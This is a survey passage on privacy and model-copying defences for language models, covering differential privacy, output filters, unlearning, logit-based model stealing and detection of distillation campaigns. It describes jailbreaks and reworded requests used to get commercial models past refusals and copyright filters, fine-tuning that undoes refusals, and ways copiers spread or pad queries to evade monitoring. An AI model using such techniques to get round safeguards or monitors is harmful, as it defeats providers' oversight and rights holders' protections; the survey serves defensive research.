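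| Units that contain the secret | Factor | Limit on the output's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | about 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 7 | about 1.2 million | no limit |

With five units, δ also grows about 3,400-fold. These are upper bounds, so a model may well not leak a secret that appears seven times in its training data, but the guarantee no longer gives any reason to expect this.

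A guarantee that looks strict can therefore fail to protect a repeated secret. If a customer's phone number appears at the foot of 40 emails that the customer wrote, it occupies 40 units when the unit is one email, but only one when the unit is one user. For a user-level guarantee, the program treats all of a person's text as one record and limits its combined influence. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) credits McMahan and colleagues with showing that such guarantees were feasible, with an acceptable loss of accuracy, when a model learns from data spread over many users' devices.

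Developers of general language models seldom know who wrote each text, so the unit they protect with differential privacy is usually the training sequence, a fixed-length piece of text. A document-level guarantee would be stronger for long texts, because a medical file that fills three sequences counts as three units under a sequence-level guarantee. Deduplication reduces the number of units that contain a secret, but any near-copies it misses still count separately.

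### From private fine-tuning to VaultGemma

Early successes came from fine-tuning. In 2021, Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues separately reported that DP-SGD could adapt a large pretrained model to a new task while keeping much of its accuracy. Privacy reduces accuracy less in fine-tuning because the model has already learned the language and needs to learn comparatively little from the sensitive data. Many developers now also train only a small set of added weights, which reduces memory use and computation. *JAX-Privacy* reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights on thousands of machines.

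Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. Unlike those fine-tuned models, it was trained privately from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence could contain part of a long document or several short ones. The tokenizer came from earlier models and was not trained privately. No larger language model privately trained from scratch seems to have appeared since. Two studies from late 2026, discussed below, still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining.

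Repeated documents weaken this guarantee because it treats each copy of a sequence as a separate unit. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. For a document with seven copies, the guarantee sets no limit on the probability of an output that would otherwise have a one in a million chance, as the last row of the table above shows. According to Sinha and McKenna, the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but it can generally supply one that occurs in many.

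To test memorisation, Google took about a million training samples, gave each model the first 50 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of these continuations, even approximately (with up to 10% of the text changed). Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, reproduced some.

The test drew its samples evenly from Google's text collections, so most of them had probably occurred only once or a few times. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested harder cases, using about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in The Pile and have only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Meta's similar-sized Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

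This result is consistent with the guarantee, because a passage with five copies occupies at least five units. It is only an approximate measure of how much VaultGemma memorised, because Google has not published the model's training data and Diwan and colleagues used The Pile as a stand-in. Some completions may also be good guesses, like those that Carlini and colleagues got from GPT-2. Still, private training seems to have helped much less with common passages than Google's result of zero suggests.

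### What the model fails to learn

VaultGemma performs far below Gemma 3 1B, Google's model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and about as well as GPT-2, from 2019. The scores below, from the technical report, are percentages on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
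| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts the gap at roughly five years of progress. Privacy may not account for all of it, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and data. The gap is largest in general knowledge, as one would expect if noise hides facts that appear in few training sequences.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that privately trained models make more false statements rather than simply leaving out the facts they failed to learn. The researchers asked models to write encyclopedia articles, split the articles into separate claims and had another model check each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which is twice as large as VaultGemma but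 trained on the same mixture of data, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, even though it was released before the Wikipedia articles were written.

Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles that were newer than its original training data. On articles about artificial intelligence, the share of correct claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without privacy, but only to 33.8% with ε = 16. With ε = 8 it was 31.6%, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics, though it kept what it knew from pretraining.

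Part of the explanation seems to be that noise flattens the model's predictions. Private models spread their probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. In a separate experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 trained without differential privacy learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε of 13 or below it learned none of the facts even at 60. These thresholds come from a very small dataset and do not carry over to VaultGemma, which learned many facts at ε = 2 with very large batches. They show how much a small organisation may lose by training privately on little data.

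### Does the guarantee protect what people care about?

Brown and colleagues argued in 2022 that text has no natural unit of privacy. Someone's illness may come up in her own messages, her sister's messages and an employer's email, so even a user-level guarantee would not cover every mention. Whether a sentence is private also depends on who wrote it, to whom and about whom, which a training program cannot determine from the text. This objection is hard to answer because even if a developer chooses a larger unit, it may not contain all the text that reveals the private information.

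Tramèr and colleagues, also in 2022, objected to treating pretraining data as public and protecting only the fine-tuning data. People post private information about themselves and others on the web, and private fine-tuning does not erase what a model memorised during pretraining. The VaultGemma report repeats this argument as a reason for private pretraining, and adds that calling a model private when only its fine-tuning was private can create a false sense of security.

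Private pretraining, conversely, does not protect data used later for fine-tuning. Google's guarantee for VaultGemma, for example, does not cover customer data that a company uses to fine-tune the model. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy on data containing planted email addresses and phone numbers. Given the text preceding each one, the model reproduced 45.8% of those that appeared 50 times.

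Defenders of differential privacy reply that it works better in practice than the formal limits suggest, even with a loose ε. The proof assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update during training and may know all the other records, while real attackers usually see only the finished model. Experiments by Noor and colleagues support this view. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion weights and planted 800 secrets, each between 1 and 50 times. Without differential privacy, Gemma 2 2B leaked 46.9% of the secrets that appeared five times and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, the four models leaked none in 9,600 tests, and none when the attacker drew ten random answers for each secret. There were also no leaks at ε = 3 or ε = 8.

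The privacy guarantee applied to single training examples. For a secret with 50 copies, the factor in the guarantee is e^250, a 109-digit number, so the guarantee offered no protection, yet the models still did not leak. Clipping without noise was much less reliable. It lowered the leakage of Llama 3.2 1B from 94.7% to 38.7% at 20 copies, but at 50 copies the model leaked every secret. Gemma 3 1B leaked more with clipping than without it.

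This evidence is limited because the attacks were simple, and Noor and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts or more samples might recover something. Some of the private models had also learned their ordinary tasks badly, and a model that has learned so little from its training data would be unlikely to repeat secrets from it. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33% accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B fell from 78.8% to 47.4% and VaultGemma from 54.1% to 32.4%. Gemma 2 2B is stronger evidence for the defence because it leaked nothing while keeping 73.8% accuracy, down from 86.5%.

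*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* questions whether hosted models need differentially private training. DP-SGD protects against an attacker who holds the weights, but API customers see only the outputs, so the provider may be giving up accuracy to stop an attack that its customers cannot carry out. This objection does not apply to developers who publish their weights.

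## Filtering outputs and unlearning after training

Deduplication, the goldfish loss and private training only help a developer who is willing to retrain the model. Someone with a finished model can check its outputs for copied text (which protects only a hosted model), train it to refuse requests for such text, or adjust its weights so that it forgets particular material.

### Checking outputs against an index

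The simplest filter checks each complete answer against the training text and discards any that match. This can leave the user without an answer, because a model that assigns a memorised passage very high probability will produce it again on every retry. The filter can also miss an answer that copies a paragraph and then departs from the source.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a finer filter, MemFree decoding, which works one token at a time. Before the system adds a token, the filter searches an index of the training text for the ten-token sequence that the token would complete. If the sequence is there, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The output therefore cannot contain any ten-token sequence from the index.

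The index has to be small and fast, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a sequence, the program feeds it into seven hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it checks the same seven positions. If any bit is 0, the program never stored that sequence. If all are 1, it probably did, although other sequences may have set those bits by chance. The filter thus never misses a stored sequence but sometimes blocks a new one. For N sequences and a false positive rate f, the row needs

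−N · ln f / (ln 2)²

bits. At a rate of 1%, that is about 9.6 bits per sequence, however long the sequences are. Ippolito and colleagues stored only sequences that occur at least ten times in The Pile, which took 1.6 GB; storing all of them would have taken 40.5 GB. One processor core can do 10,000 look-ups in about 50 milliseconds.

The filter was tested on 30,000 passages from The Pile, most of which occur many times there. It reduced the number that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model completed word for word from more than 12,000 to four. Those four each occur fewer than ten times in The Pile, so they were missing from the index.

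The filter also blocks some text that a model ought to produce. In reference summaries of US bills, about 3% of the ten-token sequences were in the index. Chance collisions would explain about a third of these, but others came from the long names of laws, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. The problem was worse in languages other than English, because GPT-Neo's vocabulary splits their words into many tokens and ten tokens may cover only a short phrase. In one Russian test, the index contained 43% of the sequences in the correct answers. A developer can reduce the problem by checking longer sequences or leaving laws and encyclopedias out of the index.

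### Near-copies that pass the filter

When MemFree blocks a token, the model often picks a close substitute and continues the passage. It may misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and". One such change in every ten tokens is enough to pass the filter, and a reader would hardly notice.

To measure how common near-copies are, Ippolito and colleagues scored each output's overlap with the original from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.75 as a copy. Even with no filter in place, this found up to twice as many memorised passages as exact matching did. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The model had a 41% chance of producing a version within five edits of one passage but only a 0.07% chance of reproducing it exactly, so an exact filter would catch fewer than one in 500 of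 those copies.

Users can also cause near-copies, deliberately or not. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot offers a filter that hides suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues found that when a prompt used a different naming convention from the original code, Copilot reproduced the code in the new style and the filter did not block it. Nobody can list every style in advance. Looser matching would catch more copies but also block more legitimate text, since there may be only a few sensible ways to write a common function.

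*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes two newer methods that change the model's probabilities instead of looking for matches. CP-Fuse runs two models trained on separate shares of the copyrighted material and chooses next-token probabilities that stay close to both, so a passage that only one model has memorised becomes less likely. CP-Fuse depends on the developer separating the material cleanly, which is difficult when near-copies are scattered across the web. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from a small model, which has usually memorised less, and keeps the large model's probabilities for everything else.

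### How a filter can leak training data

If a filter blocks all training text, then any text that gets through was not in the training set. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) based an attack on this. The attacker guesses a piece of text and arranges the prompt so that the model would almost certainly produce it. If the model doesn't, the filter has probably blocked the text, so it was probably in the training set. By testing Copilot on code from different dates, they estimated that its training data ended in October 2021.

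An attacker can extend this from membership inference to extraction by guessing one token at a time. Debenedetti and colleagues built a filter for GPT-Neo from every 20-token sequence in its training data, then added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter but not to the models' training data. The attack still recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of roughly 340,000 queries per key. With a limit of 1,000 queries an hour, extracting each key would take about two weeks. Training the model with differential privacy would not help, because the filter checks outputs directly against the original data.

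Storing only frequent sequences, as MemFree does, also limits this leak. A key that occurs once would not be in the index, so the attack could not recover it from there. However, the filter would also not stop the model from printing that key. Developers therefore need to remove secrets before training instead of relying on a filter to hide them.

Deduplication can leak in a similar way if the attacker can add material to the training set. The attacker plants altered copies of a target record and later tests whether the model learned them. If the model did not learn them, deduplication probably removed them because the target was also in the training set. On image classifiers, one version of this attack identified 98% of the targets at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

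Deduplication can also undermine a differential privacy guarantee, because one record may determine whether many others stay in the data. In a test with 256 planted near-copies, training that was supposed to have ε = 3 had a true ε of at least 22. A valid guarantee has to cover deduplication as well as training. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because they consider the risk from repeated data far worse.

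The same problem affects detectors that compare queries across all users to catch attackers who use several accounts. If such a detector rejects a query for resembling an earlier one, the sender learns that somebody else probably asked something similar.

### Refusals and the tests on books

Developers train chat assistants to refuse some requests, including requests to recite long passages from copyrighted books. This training changes how the model responds but does not necessarily remove what it has memorised. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made the deployed ChatGPT emit training text at 150 times its normal rate. They concluded in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that the alignment techniques of the time did not eliminate memorisation.

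Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, later measured how much of individual books they could recover. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This probability is tiny for ordinary text. Even if the model gave every token a probability of 90%, the probability of producing all 50 would be only 0.5%. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. As a check, they tested books published after the models were trained, and almost nothing except copyright notices and famous quotations met this threshold.

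Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but extractable passages covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, and passages the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43%. Given only the opening words, the model generated nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by a writer suing Meta, coverage was below 0.4%. The average across a training set is therefore a poor guide to how much of any one work can be extracted.

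These were plain text-completion models with no safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening passage from each book and counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words, in the right order. The results below are for the first Harry Potter book.

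| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The table can't be used to rank the models by safety, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and reported their most successful runs. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried eleven books under US copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. Each company has since released newer models, so the figures describe safeguards from 2025.

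Those safeguards did have some effect. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many jailbreak attempts as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and refused to continue after the first chapter, though it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted early runs, but the researchers got past it by changing how they made their requests.

Fine-tuning can also undo a model's refusals. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning restored word-for-word recall of copyrighted books in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which had refused direct requests for long excerpts. Fine-tuning GPT-4o and Gemini required only the companies' own APIs, not access to the weights, so a provider that sells fine-tuning also has to test the customised models for extraction.

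### How unlearning works

A developer may need to remove one book or one person's data from a model after a court order or a deletion request. Retraining without the material removes its direct influence, but it can cost as much as the original training. Unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model. The goal is for it to behave as if it had never seen a chosen set of texts (the forget set) while preserving its performance on other text (the retain set).

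Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the passage to be forgotten. Since the loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent can keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped reproducing the passage. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, warns that this can severely damage the model's general abilities. A common remedy, gradient difference, also lowers the loss on the retain set, the data the model should still handle well.

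Preference-style methods adapt a technique for training models on pairs of good and bad answers. In negative preference optimisation (NPO), a passage from the forget set serves as a bad answer with no good one beside it. Training minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the passage's probability under the current model, p₀ is its probability under the original, and β is a constant. As p falls, this expression levels off towards zero and the pressure to change the weights fades. With β = 1, once the passage is 100 times less likely than it was, the pressure is about 2% of what it was at the start. The model therefore deteriorates more slowly than it does under gradient ascent.

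Representation methods work on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally on the way to its output. A typical version minimises

‖h(forget text) − v‖² + α · ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²,

where h gives the activations at a chosen layer, h₀ gives those of the original model, v is a fixed random vector and α sets the balance between the two terms. When the forgotten topic comes up, the later layers receive something close to noise. On other topics they receive roughly what they did before.

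A developer can also keep the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by corrupting certain inputs or editing activations. *K-Bench* notes that this preserves general ability but may not remove the underlying knowledge.

### Whether the information is gone

A model that no longer answers questions about a topic may have lost the information or may only have stopped using it. To tell these apart, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retaught the model some of the unlearned facts and tested it on others that nobody could work out from them. For instance, teaching a model half of a list of unlearned birthdays gives it no clue to the rest, so if it then gives the correct dates for the other half, that information must have stayed in the weights.

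Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, and tested whether the models recovered the others. For facts learned in pretraining, this restored 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy. They also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when evaluators first add the facts by fine-tuning and then remove them. Tests that use invented facts may therefore overstate how well a method removes facts learned from the web.

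In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) used full or partial access to model internals to attack models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), they concluded that unlearning is about as robust as ordinary safety fine-tuning, and that both mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

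Forgotten knowledge can return even when the attacker has none of the forgotten material. *KUDA* (2026) cites work that restored it by fine-tuning on the retain set or by quantising the model. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Many people quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware, so they could undo the unlearning by accident.

According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO is easy to reverse because it leaves the weights at a point where a small change greatly affects the loss on the forget set. One remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, repeatedly finds the small weight change that would best restore the knowledge and trains the model to withstand it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that even this method mainly alters the dominant directions in the model's activations, which relearning easily restores. It proposes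 a method that also changes weaker directions, and reports markedly lower accuracy on a test of cyberattack knowledge after relearning. This result may not hold against attackers who design their fine-tuning around the method.

The standard benchmarks cannot establish whether unlearning has worked. *PrivUn* (2026) points out that three of them, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, cover only attackers who observe a model's outputs, not those who retrain it. *K-Bench* (September 2026) evaluates 13 methods and criticises the assumption that a set of questions and answers is enough to reveal what a model still knows.

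Suppression may be enough for some purposes when a model is hosted without a fine-tuning service, since customers cannot change the weights. *PrivUn* notes that even then, an attacker may restore forgotten knowledge by putting a few of the original examples in the prompt. A developer who publishes the weights must assume that someone will fine-tune them.

### Testing the most exposed records

Filters and unlearning lack the kind of guarantee that differential privacy gives, so the evidence that they work has to come from experiments. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni et al., 2024) re-examined several defences that also lack such a guarantee and found much more leakage than the original tests had reported. It studied image classifiers, but the evaluation mistakes it found can occur with any model.

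One mistake is to average an attack's accuracy over all records. Suppose an attacker has the files of 1,000 patients whose records trained a model and 1,000 whose records did not. An attack identifies ten of the training patients with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Its overall accuracy of 50.25% looks harmless, but ten patients have lost their privacy. Evaluators should measure how many training records an attack identifies at a very low false positive rate, and concentrate on the most vulnerable records, which are often unusual.

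Another mistake is to test a defence with an attack that is weak or not adapted to that defence. MemFree blocks exact copies of training text, so counting them would show almost no leakage. An evaluator has to look for near-copies and try to exploit the filter. To test unlearning, the evaluator has to try to reteach the model the removed material.

The remaining mistake is to compare a defence only with an unprotected model. Aerni and colleagues compared each defence they tested with DP-SGD, the private training method, tuned to give similar utility, and none protected records as well. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) adds that this held even when the formal privacy guarantee was relatively weak. Someone whose model is already trained would have to retrain it to match that baseline, but the comparison still shows how much protection they give up by not retraining.

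## Limiting what an API reveals and detecting attempts to copy a model

Deduplication, private training, filters and unlearning protect the training text but do little to stop someone copying the model itself, because a copier needs only the model's answers to ordinary questions. A provider cannot withhold those answers without closing its service. It can stop returning extra information with them, such as log-probabilities, and look for customers who seem to be collecting answers to train a copy.

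### Copies made from answers alone

In 2020, Krishna and colleagues copied text classifiers and question-answering systems built on BERT, an early Google language model. Some of their queries were random strings of words, yet the copies performed only slightly worse than the originals and cost a few hundred dollars in queries. The copies started from BERT, which was already trained on general English text, so they only had to learn the task. The same year, Wallace, Stern and Song copied commercial translation services almost as closely, then used the copies to find inputs that the real services mistranslated.

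Each of those systems performed one task. A general assistant performs many, so copying it takes many more answers, but the method is the same.

### What next-token scores reveal

To choose the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of h numbers. Its last layer turns this vector into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W · g,

where g is the hidden vector, W is a table of l × h weights and z is the list of scores. The log-probabilities are these scores minus a constant that is the same for every token. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden vector. The largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers.

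Since h numbers determine all l scores, the scores are related in fixed ways. In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden vector (a, b), the scores might be a, b and a + b, so the third is the sum of the other two for every prompt. Someone who collects enough complete lists of scores can find such relationships and work out h, the number of independent values that determine the scores. They can also use the relationships to recover W, though not exactly, because different combinations of W and g can produce the same scores.

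Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. For $4 and $12, they recovered the last layers of two small, older models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden vectors have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the last layers of these two versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so.

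OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most probable tokens. But it also offered logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to keep a chatbot from using a certain word. By combining the two, the researchers could recover the scores of all the other tokens.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In the LLaMA model above, it has 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover deeper layers and no immediate practical consequences of having the last one copied. Still, the hidden size gives an idea of a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

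The simplest defence is to remove logit bias, but developers use it to control what a model writes. A blocklist, which lets customers forbid tokens without adjusting their scores, preserves some of these uses and prevents the attack. A provider can also refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding log-probabilities while keeping logit bias has a similar effect but doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can still infer the scores from which token the model picks. Adding random noise to the scores could also stop the attack, but may make the model less useful.

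After learning of the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already, in 2023, stopped returning log-probabilities for the customer's prompt. That restriction also hinders membership inference, because an attacker needs the model's log-probabilities for a passage to calculate its perplexity. None of these changes prevents distillation, which needs only the text of the model's answers.

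### Reasoning traces and prefilled replies

Many recent models write a reasoning trace before the final answer. A student model trained on the trace can learn the steps of a solution as well as its result. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillation. A provider can hide the trace or return only a summary. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google's Gemini soon switched from showing its traces to hiding them, probably for fear of distillation.

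Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning helps protect the model from being copied, but it also makes it harder for users to check where a calculation went wrong and gives developers less information when an agent does something unexpected. Researchers lose material too, since some prominent early work on reasoning models had built on Gemini.

Hiding the reasoning trace does not fully protect it. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of jailbreaking its API to obtain hidden traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such an explanation may be good training data even if it differs from the original trace.

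Response prefilling lets a developer write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. For example, a developer might supply an opening bracket to get structured data. Someone trying to copy the model can use the same option to influence whether it starts to write out its reasoning or refuses. If the provider removes prefilling, developers have to specify the format in other ways and rewrite software that relied on it.

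### Looking for unusual queries

Queries sent to copy a model may form an unusual pattern even when each one looks ordinary. PRADA, a test that Juuti and colleagues designed for image classifiers in 2019, measures how far each new query from a customer lies from that customer's nearest earlier query. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Copying programs that make new images by slightly altering old ones produce a different distribution, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distances depart too far from a bell curve.

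PRADA works poorly on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied it to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, so it was no better than guessing.

Liu and colleagues instead compare a whole batch of incoming queries with past traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

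MMD² = (average similarity within the past traffic) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 · (average similarity between the two).

Similarity is 1 for identical queries and falls towards 0 as their meanings diverge. If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the new queries keep to one subject, their average similarity to one another might be 0.5, compared with 0.3 among past queries and 0.2 between the two sets. The result is then 0.3 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. To set the alarm without any examples of attacks, the provider compares many pairs of batches of past traffic and picks a value that only 5% of these comparisons exceed.

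With batches of 1,500 queries, the test flagged 0.3% of harmless batches and every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries came from someone copying the model. It caught 93.7% of batches when the copier sent 10% of the queries and 59.0% when the copier sent 5%. But the test needs a lot of traffic, and with batches of 100 queries it caught only about 1% of those in which the copier sent 5%.

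Liu and colleagues also tested two kinds of attacker that chose more ordinary-looking queries. On a task of classifying film reviews, the better one reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the resulting copy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. At shares of 10% or more, the test still caught every batch. Liu and colleagues warn that stronger attackers could do better.

Real traffic is harder to monitor. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran an MMD test on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The false-positive rate was 11.6%, although the alarm had been set for 1%. Liu and colleagues had drawn harmless queries from the same collections to set the threshold and to test it, whereas real users' interests change from week to week.

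### Campaigns spread over many accounts

Someone copying a model can spread the queries across many accounts so that each account's volume looks ordinary. In Khilar's experiments, 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, and tests that examined each account separately detected at most 1% of the campaigns. If the queries also look natural, no single account stands out, so the provider has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

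Groups of ordinary users also send similar prompts. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. Khilar argues that a provider can detect a campaign to copy its model only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week.

This limits how often any test can catch the campaign. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, a harmless group sends queries that look just like the campaign's. The test must raise the alarm equally often for both. If false alarms may occur in at most a fraction α of weeks, the test's probability of catching the campaign is at most α/π. For example, if harmless lookalikes appear in 20% of weeks and false alarms may occur in at most 1% of weeks, the provider would catch the campaign at most 5% of the time.

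Khilar's most robust detector measures how each account's questions differ from the previous four weeks' traffic. It then looks for accounts that differ in the same direction (towards mathematics, say), regardless of the size of the difference. A copier who pads each account with everyday questions makes the difference smaller but hardly changes its direction.

Khilar fixed the design and then tested it on 17 later weeks of WildChat. To measure what a copier would gain, Khilar trained a small student model on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from each campaign and tested it on school mathematics. The student model had scored 3.5% before this training.

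| Questions in the campaign | Detection rate | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems from a training dataset | 100% | 10.4 points |
| Half of those, half everyday questions | 57% | 7.6 points |
| Real users' questions, half of them on mathematics | 4% | 2.2 points |

The false alarm rate was 1.9%. The most successful campaign that escaped every detector used mathematics problems rewritten in the style of real users. It gained 4.4 points, or 42% of what the unpadded campaign gained. Evading detection therefore reduced the gain, at least for one small student model and one benchmark.

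Copying accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in these tests. Fifty accounts among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%, and Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable at shares of 2.5% or below. The detector also reacts to any coordinated change of subject. It raised an alarm every time ten accounts worked through a standard mathematics test, as a company evaluating the model might do.

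Both detectors learn what is normal from past traffic, so a copying campaign that grows slowly can become part of the baseline. This cut the detection rate for Khilar's unpadded campaign from 98% to 32%. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, when copiers supplied 5% of the reference traffic, the test flagged 62.7% of harmless batches but only 0.3% of batches in which 5% of the queries were copying queries. A provider can compare new traffic with an older, trusted sample, but that sample gradually goes out of date.

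Khilar also proposes slowing a suspicious group at random times to see whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that shifted its work, but it also flagged a legitimate team with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 per account. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

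Besides analysing queries, Anthropic linked accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Khilar's results suggest that providers should combine such links with query analysis. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method could recover at least 96% of the whole group, assuming the provider knew the campaign's size.

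Bans had limited effect because the companies bought access from resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints. Lawfare mentions an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries. Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate cites a letter from OpenAI to the House committee on strategic competition with China.

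Later campaigns were larger or harder to spot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Khilar, the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has reported involved more than 151 million exchanges in three months through over 3,500 accounts. Anthropic could link the accounts because they all used one fixed prompt. Another operator passed on almost 300,000 requests from real customers in ten days through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. Such relays may be impossible to detect from queries alone, because the questions come from ordinary users.

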